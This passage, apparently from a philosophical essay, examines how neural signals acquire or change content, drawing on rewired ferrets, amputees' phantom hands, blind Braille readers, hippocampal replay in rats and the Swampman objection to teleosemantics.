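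This distinction concerns how the activity feels, which need not match what it represents, so whether a signal's content dominates or defers is a separate question. For example, Hurley and Noë discuss blind people who wear a camera that drives vibrators on their back. After practice, sometimes only a few minutes, the wearers perceive objects at a distance in front of them, although they may still feel the vibrations if they attend to them. The activity in the touch areas of their brains arguably now represents objects in the room, whatever it feels like.

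### Ferrets with light in the auditory cortex

In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted fibres from the retina to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed with input from the eyes and came to resemble the visual cortex. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found an orderly map of the retina there instead of the usual map of sound frequencies. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that cells that responded most strongly to edges of the same orientation formed clusters, as they do in the primary visual cortex. The cells were about as selective for orientation as normal visual cells, though their map was less orderly.

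These findings show what the cells correlate with, but not what the rest of the brain does with their firing. Sur's laboratory published a behavioural test of this in 2000, using ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test. The ferrets learned to go left when their normal hemisphere received a light and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere. If the ferrets' brains treated activity in the auditory cortex as a sign of sound, the ferrets should have gone right, but they went left, as they had learned to do for light.

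Makin and Krakauer (2023) report in *Against cortical reorganisation* that when the researchers destroyed the visual thalamus, the ferrets' ability to detect the light changed little. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly impaired the ferrets' detection of light but not of sound, so they had been relying on that cortex to see.

Makin and Krakauer still doubt that the auditory cortex had taken on a new function. They suggest that the primary areas for different senses do much the same things with whatever input they receive, including detecting a signal. A ferret doesn't need cells tuned to orientation to notice that a light is on. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through a normal one, but that doesn't require a map of orientations either. In Baker and colleagues' terms, *light* is a Level 3 content of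 the rewired cortex, but there is no similar evidence that the ferrets used the information about orientation that its cells carried.

Ned Block put a different doubt to Hurley and Noë. The cortex's representational role might have changed while its activity still felt like sound. For a theory of content, the change in role would still count as a change.

A theory based on typical triggers implies that the firing represents light, because light causes it. A functional-role account implies the same, because the firing leads the ferret to do what it does when it sees a light. But if natural selection favoured the auditory cortex for responding to sounds, a theory based on evolved functions seems to imply that the firing represents a sound. The firing would then be false every time the ferret correctly went left. A defender of this theory can reply that selection favoured primary sensory cortex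 for finding patterns in whatever input it gets. The rewired cortex would then have the derived function of matching light, as a chameleon's new shade of yellow has the function of matching a wall. The history of selection fits both descriptions of the cortex's function, as it did with the bacteria's magnets.

The ferrets also show that we can't identify a signal's content from what the areas that receive it usually process. Hurley and Noë note that the rewired cortex kept its connections with other auditory areas and formed none with the visual cortex. Its signals therefore went to areas that normally process sound, but the ferret still responded as it did to light. Millikan can accept this, because turning left brought success only if there was a light.

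### Whether the vehicle stayed the same

In his 2009 book *Out of Our Heads*, Noë concluded from the ferrets that conscious experience can change while the underlying neural activity stays the same. The Bounds of Cognition's *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010) objects that the structure of the auditory cortex did not stay the same. The surgeons altered only its input, but the cortex then developed differently. Sharma and colleagues found that its horizontal connections were patchier and more regularly spaced than those in a normal auditory cortex, though less so than those in a visual one. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, also found changes in its connections with the opposite hemisphere. An orientation-tuned cell in a network like this is therefore not the same vehicle as the one that represents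 a sound at that location in a normal ferret.

The objection seems right, and the ferrets' age strengthens it. The surgeons operated the day after birth, when these cells had had little time to represent sounds for these animals. If a signal's content depends on what an individual has learned, these signals had no old content to lose. The experiment shows that a signal's location in the brain doesn't fix its content. To find out whether an established signal can change its content, we need to study animals or people whose brains were already using the signal before the change.

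### Phantom hands

Many people who lose an arm continue to feel it. Some of them feel a touch on the face both there and on the missing arm. The usual explanation relies on the map of the body in the primary somatosensory cortex. The hand's area lies next to the face's, and in monkeys that have lost all feeling from an arm, the hand area starts to respond to touches on the lower face. Hurley and Noë treat phantom touches as a case of dominance, in which input from the face activates the arm's part of the cortex but the activity there still feels like a touch on the arm.

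Others doubt that the face takes over in this way. The review *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* points out that the monkeys' hand area responds to the face much more weakly than the face area does. Makin and Krakauer add that when researchers cut a nerve in a monkey's hand, most of the apparent takeover happened at once. This suggests that the injury uncovered weak existing connections.

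They also criticise the usual way of drawing the maps, which assigns each spot in the cortex to whichever body part excites it most. If the missing part is not in the comparison, the method has to assign its area to another part. In one study, researchers numbed a finger, and its neighbours seemed to have invaded its area. But the researchers found a similar apparent invasion in scans from before the anaesthetic when they left a finger out of the analysis.

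Most studies of amputees had compared them with other people, so they could not show whether anyone's map of the body in the cortex had changed. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of three adults before and after they lost an arm, with one of them followed for five years. The participants pursed their lips and moved each finger or, after the amputation, tried to move each missing finger. Each finger's pattern of activity six months after the amputation correlated with its pattern beforehand at between 0.68 and 0.91. A decoder trained on the scans from before the amputation could also classify the phantom movements. At each person's last scan, its accuracy was about 90% for two participants and 67% for the third, who had had trouble moving the hand before losing it. All these figures were better than chance. Lip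 activity did not spread into the hand area.

Three people are too few to show that adult maps never change, and there were slight signs that the fingers' patterns had become less distinct. All three participants had vivid phantom hands that they could move at will, so the results may not extend to amputees without them. However, 26 other amputees, who had lost a limb 23.5 years earlier on average, had similar maps. The study tested lip movements rather than touches, so it doesn't explain why a touch on the face can feel like a touch on a missing arm. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015) found in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* that phantom pain was independent of remapping, so a takeover doesn't seem to explain the pain either.

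If Schone and colleagues are right, the hand area has lost its old input without gaining a new one. It still becomes active when the person tries to move the phantom hand, though not when they only imagine moving it. Schone and colleagues propose that signals from elsewhere in the brain, such as commands to move, maintain the map.

Makin and Krakauer say they use "representation" loosely, to mean a correlation between neural responses and something in the body or its surroundings. After an amputation, there is no finger for the activity to correlate with. The vehicle stayed the same in the scans, but theories of content disagree about what it now represents. On a theory of selected functions, the pattern for the index finger still represents that finger as moving, so it is false. On a theory of typical triggers, it may represent an attempt to move the finger, in which case it is true. Before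 the operation, attempts and movements usually occurred together, so there was little reason to distinguish these contents. Part of the activity might also be an instruction to move, which can go unfulfilled without being false.

A signal for a missing finger shows no sign of having lost its old function, since, like the damaged pineal gland, it can keep a function that it can no longer perform. It also has no obvious new function that would give it a different content. Touch on the cheek already has its own part of the cortex, so the person would gain little from using the hand area to detect it.

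### Touch in the visual cortex

The visual cortex of people blind from birth or early childhood becomes active when they read Braille. Researchers have investigated what this activity does using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse from outside the head induces a current in the cortex. Ptito, Fumal and Maertens De Noordhout (2008), in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers*, applied single pulses across the visual cortex. Blindfolded sighted people reported only flashes of light, but some of the blind readers felt touches on their fingers, and where they felt them depended on which part of the cortex was stimulated.

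*Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia* (Kupers, Fumal and colleagues, 2006) had reported a similar effect in blind people who had learned to use a device that presents patterns on the tongue. When a magnetic pulse stimulated their visual cortex, they felt touches on the tongue. Sighted people who had trained with the device while blindfolded performed equally well with it but felt no such touches.

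These experiments combine a changed input with an artificial cause. If the visual cortex has only its evolved function of responding to light, the pulse should produce a false signal of light in both blind and sighted people. If learning has given it a new function in Braille readers, the pulse should produce a false signal of touch in them, and some did report feeling touch.

Other results are harder to interpret. In *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming* (2007), Kupers, Pappens and colleagues found that blind readers made more errors after repeated pulses to the visual cortex, but not after pulses to the primary somatosensory cortex. Makin and Krakauer see a similar result from 1997 as a warning sign, because the visual cortex should not contribute more to touch than the touch cortex does. They add that the effects of repeated pulses spread to other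 areas, and that pulses to the visual cortex can also disrupt how blind people process word meanings. The disturbed signals might therefore represent words instead of touches. But Hurley and Noë report that some blind readers in the 1997 study felt missing or extra dots, which sounds more like an error about touch.

Makin and Krakauer also argue that many "visual" areas beyond the primary one were never exclusively visual. One such area responds when sighted people see pictures of bodies and when blind people recognise body parts by touch. Even in sighted people, MT and its neighbours carry information about movement that a person feels or hears. If such an area evolved to represent movement through any sense, its signals keep their content when they come to depend on touch instead of sight, though the activity might then come to feel like touch.

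Whether the visual cortex acquires a new function seems to depend on the age at which someone goes blind. Hurley and Noë cite a study in which the visual cortex was active during Braille reading in people who had lost their sight at about eight. In people who had lost it at 14 or 15, other researchers found no such activity, and pulses to the visual cortex did not disturb their reading. When the cortex does acquire a new function, it may keep the old one. Makin and Krakauer describe children with dense cataracts from birth who had surgery as late as age 12. They could see something immediately afterwards, and they were susceptible to an illusion in which converging lines make two equal lengths look different. If their visual cortex had already acquired another function, it could still support vision. A new function can therefore start before the old one ends, and a signal may have both in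 the meantime.

### Visual cells that control a tone

Researchers can also leave a signal's input alone and give it a new output. *Retraining the Brain's Vision Center to Take Action*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU), describes how Ryan Neely, Jose Carmena and colleagues did this with 12 rats. They implanted electrodes in the visual cortex and connected them to a device that raised or lowered the pitch of a tone, depending on which cells were active. They chose the cells arbitrarily and gave each rat a sweet drink only when it moved the tone in one direction. Over several sessions, all the rats learned to produce the right pattern of firing, and they did equally well in the dark and with the lights on.

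The most natural description of the pattern's content is an instruction, such as *raise the tone*. Neither the pattern's evolved function nor its typical trigger suggests this content, because the cells evolved to respond to what an animal sees, and the rat's own brain produces the pattern, even in the dark. On Garson and Papineau's account, the pattern has the new function because learning favoured it for its effect on the tone. In related experiments that support this explanation, mice could not learn the task when researchers switched off cells in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps animals learn from the results of their behaviour.

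The signal may keep its old content even as it instructs the device. If the same cells still send signals to other visual areas, those areas may respond to the pattern as they would if something were in view. In the dark, a single burst of firing could then successfully instruct the device while falsely indicating to the rest of the visual system that something is there.

### When a content changes

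The four kinds of theory give these answers for brains that have had time to adapt:

| Signal | Evolved function | Learned function | Typical trigger | Present role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flash makes a rewired ferret's auditory cortex fire | *Sound*, or *light* if the cortex evolved to handle any input | *Light* | *Light* | *Light* |
| An amputee tries to move a phantom finger | *Finger moving* | *Finger moving* | *Attempt to move finger* | *Finger moving* |
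| A magnetic pulse excites a blind Braille reader's visual cortex | *Light* | *Touch on finger* | *Touch on finger* | *Touch on finger* |
| A rat's visual cortex produces the rewarded pattern | *Something in view* | *Raise the tone* | Unclear | *Raise the tone* |

Learned function and present role agree throughout, so we have to look at the period of adaptation to tell them apart. In Shea's example, a person wears goggles that shift everything by 15 degrees. Suppose the shift is to the right. An object 15 degrees to the left now produces the visual state that used to represent *straight ahead*, so the wearer reaches straight ahead and misses by 15 degrees. After some practice, the same state makes her reach 7 degrees to the left, and she misses by 8.

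If the state represents whatever now triggers it, its content became *15 degrees left* as soon as she put the goggles on. Her visual system was then never wrong, and we have to attribute every miss to her arm. If the state keeps its old function, it still represents *straight ahead* and is wrong by 15 degrees. If it represents the direction in which it now sends her hand, it represents *7 degrees left* and is wrong by 8, the size of her miss, but its content changes with almost every reach. A theorist who bases content on learned functions can say that the state acquires the content *15 degrees left* once the new connections persist because they bring her hand to the object. Between the first miss and that point, its content may be indeterminate.

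Testing her other hand would help show what has adapted. If she has practised only with her right hand and her left still misses by 15 degrees, then only the mechanism that guides her right hand has adapted. On a consumer-based theory, the same visual state could then have a new content for her right hand and keep its old content for her left.

A case that Hurley and Noë take from James Taylor's 1962 work suggests that contents change one use at a time. A man wore goggles that swapped left and right. At one stage he saw an object on the wrong side and a ghostly copy of it on the correct side. After he had practised riding a bicycle, buildings appeared in their true positions, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed. The writing looked normal only after he had practised reading.

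Practice also matters for the blind people with cameras. They perceive objects in front of them only if they control the camera themselves. When the camera is still or someone else moves it, they report only touches on the skin, even though the vibrations still depend on what is in front of the camera. A theory based on learning can explain why control matters, because moving the camera lets people check their guesses about the objects. A theory based on typical triggers doesn't explain this.

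Defining a signal's content by its typical trigger also gives arbitrary dates for a change of content, and nothing in the brain need change on those dates. Suppose a woman loses a hand at 40, and touches on her face then excite the hand area of her brain as often as touches on her hand used to. If we count triggers over her whole life, the hand remains the more common trigger until she is 80. If we count only the past month, the face becomes more common after about two weeks.

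Hurley and Noë consider whether the cortex defers when the new input comes from a different sense, or when the change happens early in life. Neither rule fits people who, for as long as they can remember, have seen colours when they hear words. In these people, spoken words activate an area that responds to colour, and the activity still feels like colour. Hurley and Noë propose that deference depends on how the input changes as the person moves. A learned function suggests another condition, that the new input must serve a use the old input no longer serves. The old input still served its old use in people who hear words in colour, who also see ordinary colours, and in the sighted people who trained with the tongue device.

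The rats' device could separate learned function from present role more clearly. Suppose a rat has learned to raise the tone with one pattern and lower it with another, and the researchers swap the connections without warning, so that the pattern that used to raise the tone now lowers it. If content depends on learning, that pattern is still an instruction to raise the tone, and the device has failed to carry it out. If content depends on present effects outside the body, as on Harman's account without its appeal to a normal context, the pattern is now an instruction to lower the tone, and the rat has issued the wrong instruction. The rat will presumably keep producing the old pattern for a while and go without its drink. What it learned before the swap explains why it persists, but a content that changed with the wiring would not explain this.

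## Signals used in planning, memory and sleep

A healthy brain often produces signals for things that aren't present, without any stimulation from an electrode. For example, a person may think of a shop across town while planning dinner, or dream of a house she left years ago.

Thoughts about absent things have sometimes seemed impossible to explain physically. In a 1957 argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm concluded that being about something can't be a physical relation between a thought and its object. A physical relation can hold only between things that exist. The sun can't shine on a garden that doesn't exist, but a child can love Santa Claus. One reply is that we build thoughts of unreal things out of thoughts of real ones, such as a unicorn out of a horse and a horn.

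A rat thinking of a distant corner of its maze is an easier case, because the corner exists and the rat has usually been there. The rat is also not making a mistake if its brain is using the signal from its place cells to plan a route rather than to track where it is. To find out which it is doing, we have to look at how the brain uses that signal.

### Place cells on the move and at rest

As a rat explores a box, each of its place cells fires mainly in one area, called the cell's place field. A researcher who records from enough of these cells can work out where the rat is from their firing alone. Shea points out that cells with neighbouring fields need not be next to each other in the hippocampus. However, cells for nearby places tend to activate one another.

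When the rat stops or falls asleep, groups of place cells fire in short bursts. These usually coincide with sharp-wave ripples, which are brief, fast oscillations in hippocampal electrical activity. Within a burst, the cells often fire in the order the rat would cross their place fields. Researchers call this replay when the order matches a route the rat has taken. *Is there a pilot in the brain?*, a review, reports that a replay compresses the original experience into about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Some sequences run backwards, and others combine parts of routes the rat has never put together.

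### Sequences that lead to a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day but changed the next day. The unpredictable well was different on each of the first 19 trials of a day, so each of those trips home started from a different place.

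The researchers recorded 103 to 250 active cells in each session. They used the cells' place fields to translate bursts of firing during pauses into positions in the arena, and found 2,028 bursts that traced a smooth path. These lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 and 199 centimetres. When a rat was away from home, the paths ended at the home well more often than at any other well. They also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the paths tended to match that route and represented home less.

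A sequence can precede a choice without helping to cause it. The rat might choose its route using other parts of its brain, and the hippocampus might merely reflect the choice. In a comment on the study, Schmidt and Redish noted that researchers still had to discover what generates the sequences and how the brain uses them. More recently, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reported that sequences in the three seconds before an animal sets off distinguish between its possible destinations, but this finding is also a correlation.

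### Interrupting the ripples

Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, tested whether rats need the neural activity that occurs during ripples to perform a spatial memory task. The rats ran on a W-shaped track and got a reward for visiting its arms in the order centre, left, centre, right. After visiting an outer arm, a rat always had to return to the centre, but from there it had to remember which outer arm it had last visited and choose the other one.

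In six rats, a computer detected each ripple and triggered a pulse that ended it within 25 milliseconds and quietened cells in CA1, part of the hippocampus, for about a tenth of a second. Four control rats received the pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds after detection, after the ripple had ended, and four others had no implants. Over eight days, all six rats with interrupted ripples learned the choice from the centre more slowly than all eight others, and they did worse at it on the last two days. They learned to return to the centre as well as the others did, and their place fields were just as stable.

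This suggests that the brain uses place cells in at least two ways. Firing that tracks the rat's position may be enough for the rule about returning to the centre, while the other rule also requires something that happens during ripples. But the pulse silenced cells regardless of what their firing represented, so the experiment doesn't show that the rats needed sequences about particular routes. The pulse may also have missed some sequences, since *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) found that replay can occur without ripples.

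Ripples during sleep also seem to matter for memory. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) reported that rats did worse on a spatial task when researchers suppressed ripples after training. The newer *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* used four rats that could learn new associations quickly because they had already learned six. Interrupting ripples during sleep and rest after the rats encountered the new associations interfered with this fast learning. Four rats is a small sample, and interrupting ripples can't show which sequences mattered.

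According to *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, animals can take new paths to a goal that stays in the same place even when their hippocampus isn't working. Pfeiffer and Foster moved the goal every day in their experiment, which demands more of memory.

A more direct test of content would be to identify sequences as they happen and interrupt only those that lead to one goal. If the rat then chose that goal less often, but chose other goals as often as before, we would have good evidence that what the sequences represent affects what the rat does.

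### The same place, or a new content?

Suppose the cell for the home well fires while the rat is resting a metre away. The cell may still represent the home well, with the brain now using it to consider, plan or remember a visit. Alternatively, the cell's content may change offline, perhaps to *reward* or to some other place.

Pfeiffer and Foster's results favour the first possibility, that the cells stand for the same places offline. The researchers decoded the offline firing using the cells' place fields, which should have produced nonsense if the cells now stood for different places. Instead, the decoding produced smooth paths. When they scrambled which cell had which field, at most 2% of the scrambled versions worked as well. They had selected bursts whose decoded paths were smooth, but had not selected them for leading to the home well or matching the rat's next route.

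But the key can only reveal places. More than half of the bursts in every session failed the tests for a smooth path, and some of these may have represented something else, or nothing. A cell could also come to represent something more offline, such as the value of going to a place, and the key would not detect it.

### Shea on maps and suppositions

Shea explains offline firing by a structural correspondence, like the one that let the robot plan a route between rooms. Let V be a relation between vehicles, H a relation between things in the world, and f a function that assigns a thing to each vehicle. There is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles,

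V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In the rat, V holds between two cells when one tends to activate the other, f assigns each cell its place, and H holds between two places when they are close together. Shea says a correspondence fixes content only if the brain's processing is systematically sensitive to V, H matters to the outcome the system has the function of achieving, and the correspondence directly explains how the system achieves that outcome. If these conditions are met, one cell's activating another represents that their places are close together.

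Suppose a rat at A wants to reach G, and its cells run through two sequences, A–B–G and A–C–D–G. If the rat follows the sequence that reaches G first, it takes the shorter route. If someone has since put a wall between B and G, the link between the cells for B and G is false, like the robot's link for a bricked-up door. But the firing of the cell for B is not false, even though the rat is still at A.

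Shea calls indicative content "descriptive" and imperative content "directive". Co-activation is descriptive because the rat relies on the places being close together and does nothing to bring them closer. The rat might also use a single place cell directively. Shea imagines that, once the rat has chosen a route, the cell for the next place becomes active as a target, and the rat moves to reduce the difference between this target and the activity that signals its current position. He offers this as a possible mechanism, not an experimental finding.

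When a single cell fires while a rat plans a route, the firing seems to be neither a description nor an instruction. Shea considers two explanations. The firing may have an incomplete content, like the name "Paris", which picks out a city but is neither true nor false. Or it may be a supposition, such as *suppose you were at B*. The first explanation makes the rat's reasoning simpler, because the rat needs only descriptions of which places are close together. The second avoids the claim that a complete content, *you are at B*, becomes incomplete whenever the rat stops to plan. Shea does not choose between them.

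On both explanations, the cell continues to pick out the same place. Shea counts the mode, such as describing or supposing, as part of a representation's content, so in his terms the content changes offline. If we reserve "content" for the place and treat the mode as a matter of use, the content stays the same. This part of the disagreement is about words, but how the brain uses the firing still affects what counts as getting something wrong:

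| How the brain uses the cell for B | What the firing contributes | What would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To track the rat's position | *You are at B* | The rat is elsewhere |
| To work out a route | *Suppose you were at B* | Nothing, but a link from B to another place may be false |
| To steer | *Go to B* | The rat fails to get there, so the instruction is unfulfilled |
| To predict the rat's movements | *You will be at B* | The rat goes another way |
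| To record a past run | *You were at B* | The rat was never there |

We can't tell from Pfeiffer and Foster's results which of the last four uses a given sequence has. If the sequences regularly traced routes that the rats then rejected, that would suggest supposition. Earlier researchers had seen place-cell activity sweep through positions ahead of a rat at a choice point, which led to the hypothesis that rats use it to evaluate alternatives.

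A sleeping animal has no route to choose, so replay during sleep more plausibly serves memory than planning. But replay is often a poor record of recent experience. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, note that it can depart systematically from the order, statistics and even content of that experience. They propose that replay results from simple processes that facilitate memory. If so, the brain may be using a backward sequence to strengthen a memory of the places along the route, and the sequence need not be a false record of a backward run.

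Skills may be rehearsed in a similar way. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026), in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, found replay in the dorsal striatum of mice that had learned a skill. What the mice replayed predicted how much they later improved. If a striatal signal instructs an awake mouse to move, a mouse that lies still while its brain rehearses the signal isn't failing to carry out the instruction.

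### Borrowing content from online use

Offline firing is a problem for the theory that a cell represents whatever triggers it. When a rat rests a metre from the home well, other cells, not the well, trigger the well's place cell during replay, and a change inside the hippocampus may trigger those other cells. If the theory counts every firing, it may have to include *resting elsewhere* in the cell's content. If it counts only firing in the place field, the content can remain *home well*, but the theory then seems to imply that every replay is a mistake.

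The theorist can say that the cell gets its content from its online use, when the rat is moving about, and keeps that content when it fires offline. Pfeiffer and Foster's key works this way. The two states also differ physically. A slower rhythm called theta is strong while a rat explores and weakens around the bursts, so the theorist can separate the states without first assuming what the cells represent. But this difference doesn't explain why exploration, rather than rest, should settle the content. Even with the right content, the theorist has to explain why a cell that fires for an absent place isn't in error, which requires an account of how the brain uses the firing.

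Theorists who define a signal's function by its history of selection can explain both points. Place cells help a rat find its way because their firing matches its position as it moves, and replay helps it learn or plan because the cells keep their links to those places. If replay has benefited rats in this way, evolution or learning may have favoured the mechanisms that produce it, which would give offline firing a function of its own. Firing caused by an electrode has no such history, although the cell may be the same.

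Whether the firing is an error depends on how the brain uses it, whether it was caused by an electrode or by natural replay. If a current excites the home cell while the rat is running, and its brain uses the firing to track its position, the firing is false. If the current excites the cell during a pause, it may start a sequence that the brain treats as a supposition, in which case the rat has only considered an irrelevant route. A natural replay would be an error, much like a hallucination, if it convinced the rat that it was already at the home well.

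Shea's account also allows a cell to have content that does not come from its own online firing. He imagines adding a new place cell that never responds to the rat's position but has the right links to other cells. It would represent a place because of those links, just as an unlabelled point on a map represents a location because of its distance from labelled ones. The other cells still need a connection to actual places.

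### Before the first visit

Content can't be inherited from online use if there has been no online use. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2011), in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, reported that place cells fire in sequences that match the order in which they will later fire in a place the animal has not yet visited. They called this preplay. (Shea also uses the word for sequences that precede a run through familiar surroundings.)

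The hippocampus probably has some sequences ready and uses one of them for a new track. The sequence then helps to explain which cell comes to represent which part of the track. If the rat had never seen or otherwise encountered the new place, it wasn't already representing it, because nothing connected the sequence to that place rather than to another. Shea describes a similar case, in which a child learns to recite "one, two, three" before she can count. The order of the words becomes useful to her later, but it doesn't represent anything about numbers until she uses it to count.

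On this explanation, the first preplayed sequences have no content about the track, although the same sequences may gain it after the rat has run the track a few times. Shea's theory implies this, because it requires the correspondence between cells and places to help explain what the rat achieves. A researcher can use recordings from the later runs to translate the earlier firing into positions on the track, but the rat's brain had no way to do this at the time.

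In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats saw food in one arm of a track they had not yet explored. During a later rest, their place cells fired in sequences that matched the arm with the food, but not the other arm. This finding is disputed. The paper's reviewers objected that it contradicted Dragoi and Tonegawa, who had found preplay (sequences that match a track before the animal explores it) without showing the animals a goal. The reviewers also noted that forward and backward sequences were about equally common, which is unexpected if the rats were constructing a path towards the food.

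Another reason for caution is that some bursts would match a track by chance. Five cells can fire in 120 orders, so if the order were random, about 10 of 600 bursts would match a given track in one direction or the other. Researchers have to show they found more matches than this.

If preplay requires a view of the goal, it is a weaker test of whether offline content is inherited. A rat that can see an arm and knows the track it joins already has some connection with the places in that arm. Its cells could represent those places through their links to cells for familiar places, as Shea's added cell does. If preplay also occurs before the rat has any contact with a place, those early sequences can't be about that place, however closely they match the rat's later runs there.

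## Signals without a history or without a user

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a creature whose brain states, like the earliest preplayed sequences, might not yet be about anything. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical duplicate. The duplicate, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell him from Davidson.

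Davidson concluded that Swampman would mean nothing by his words and have no thoughts, at least until he acquired a suitable past. His reason was that Swampman had never learned the words he used or met the friends he seemed to recognize. Davidson was not defending teleosemantics, but his example became one of the most influential objections to it.

Suppose a heron takes off in front of Swampman during the first second of his existence. One of his MT cells fires, as Davidson's would have, and his eyes turn upward. This signal has the usual cause and effects and lacks only the history, whereas the signal in the electrode case had its usual history but an unusual cause.

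### The argument against teleosemantics

1. If teleosemantics is true, a state has content only if past selection or learning gave a function to it or to the mechanisms that produce or use it.
2. Nothing in Swampman has such a past when he first appears.
3. So if teleosemantics is true, none of his states has content at that moment.
4. But some of his states do have content at that moment.
5. So teleosemantics is false.

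The second premise is part of the story. Swampman did not evolve, no one designed him, and no machine copied him from Davidson.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, everyone can agree that Swampman does not remember Davidson's life and can't be right in thinking he is on his way home to his wife. The fourth premise should therefore claim only that some of his states are true or false in the ordinary way, which is all the objection requires. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, suggests plausible candidates: the thoughts that the water he is standing in is wet and that the bank would be a drier place to sit.

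### Millikan's historical kinds

Millikan (2014) denies the fourth premise. In *On Swampkinds*, she first asks whether the dispute is only about words. A man who thinks of his wife usually has human ancestors, a past that involves her, a certain arrangement of neurons and a disposition to respond to her. Because these features nearly always occur together, our ordinary use of "thinking" may not settle what to say when one of them is absent. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* takes a similar view, treating the matter as a choice between two ways of defining meaning. Millikan believes the dispute is about more than words, because psychologists need to know which creatures their generalisations cover.

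Millikan defines a real kind as a group whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. Samples of gold are alike because of their inner structure. Frogs are alike because their genes are copies of earlier genes and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Davidson belongs to one real kind with other humans because of their shared history, and to another with Swampman because of their identical structure, but it doesn't follow that Swampman and other humans belong to a real kind together. Lightning could have assembled any of a continuous series of objects, from Swampman to the Eiffel Tower, and Millikan finds no natural boundary in that series between the ones that think and the ones that don't.

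She also argues that nothing in Swampman works properly or improperly. On her view, if his brain would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Because nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, she concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and does not think at all.

Dretske used a car to make this conclusion easier to accept. He imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling, by chance, a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. No one made the gauge to measure anything, so it may be wrong to call it broken, though we are tempted to. If so, perhaps we should also resist attributing thoughts to Swampman.

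Shea identifies a gap in Millikan's reply. Humans are a historical kind, but they are also physical objects, and when Swampman falls off a cliff he accelerates as a human would. We therefore need a reason to think that generalisations about beliefs belong with those about ancestry and not with those about falling. The reason can't be that generalisations about beliefs would fail for Swampman, because anyone who treats him as believing that the bank is dry will correctly predict that he walks towards it.

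Shea adds that under standard teleosemantics, a creature with no evolutionary history would have no contents even after a long life of learning. Garson and Papineau's theory avoids this result, because synapses in Swampman's brain could compete as soon as he began to learn.

### Papineau's appeal to the actual world

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, replies differently, allowing that Swampman might have beliefs. He distinguishes the role we associate with a word from whatever fills that role. We associate "water" with the role of a clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemists discovered that H₂O fills it. The possibility that XYZ fills this role in some other world is no objection to chemistry. Similarly, Papineau takes teleosemantics to claim that, in the actual world, states with certain histories of selection fill the role we associate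 with beliefs. Swampman shows at most that something else could have filled it. In effect, Papineau limits the first premise to actual creatures, so the argument's conclusion no longer follows.

Papineau adopted this reply because a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople if they have no thoughts. He first answered that they might still be conscious. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows and pigs are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing people seems worse partly because they have plans and relationships, which Swamppeople could not have without thoughts. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had raised a similar problem about medicine. In their example, a silicon implant restores a patient's lost ability to form certain beliefs. It would be absurd for her to complain if she learned that the implant had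 assembled itself by chance overnight.

Papineau agrees with these judgements but says they concern the role, not what fills it. A traveller dying of thirst would happily drink XYZ, because it fills the same role as water. This answer is reasonable, but if we care only about the role, then history explains what representation is without explaining anything that matters to the patient or to Swampman.

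Papineau's reply also depends on few or no creatures like Swampman being real. If there were plenty, he accepts that selection would not fill the role and teleosemantics would be false. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to use this against him with an argument in the spirit of the original objection that does not rely on a fictitious creature. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp*, suggests treating thought experiments like Swampman as illustrations of how scientists reason, not as specimens of a kind. On that approach it doesn't matter that Swampman is imaginary. We can still ask whether a neuroscientist studying his brain would explain its workings any differently than those of an ordinary brain, and it is hard to see why she would.

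Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. Being H₂O is what makes something water, because it explains the properties by which we recognise water. Water also covers 71% of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. A history of selection doesn't explain a belief's present effects in the way that being H₂O explains water's properties. Those effects depend on the brain's present structure, so Swampman's states have them too.

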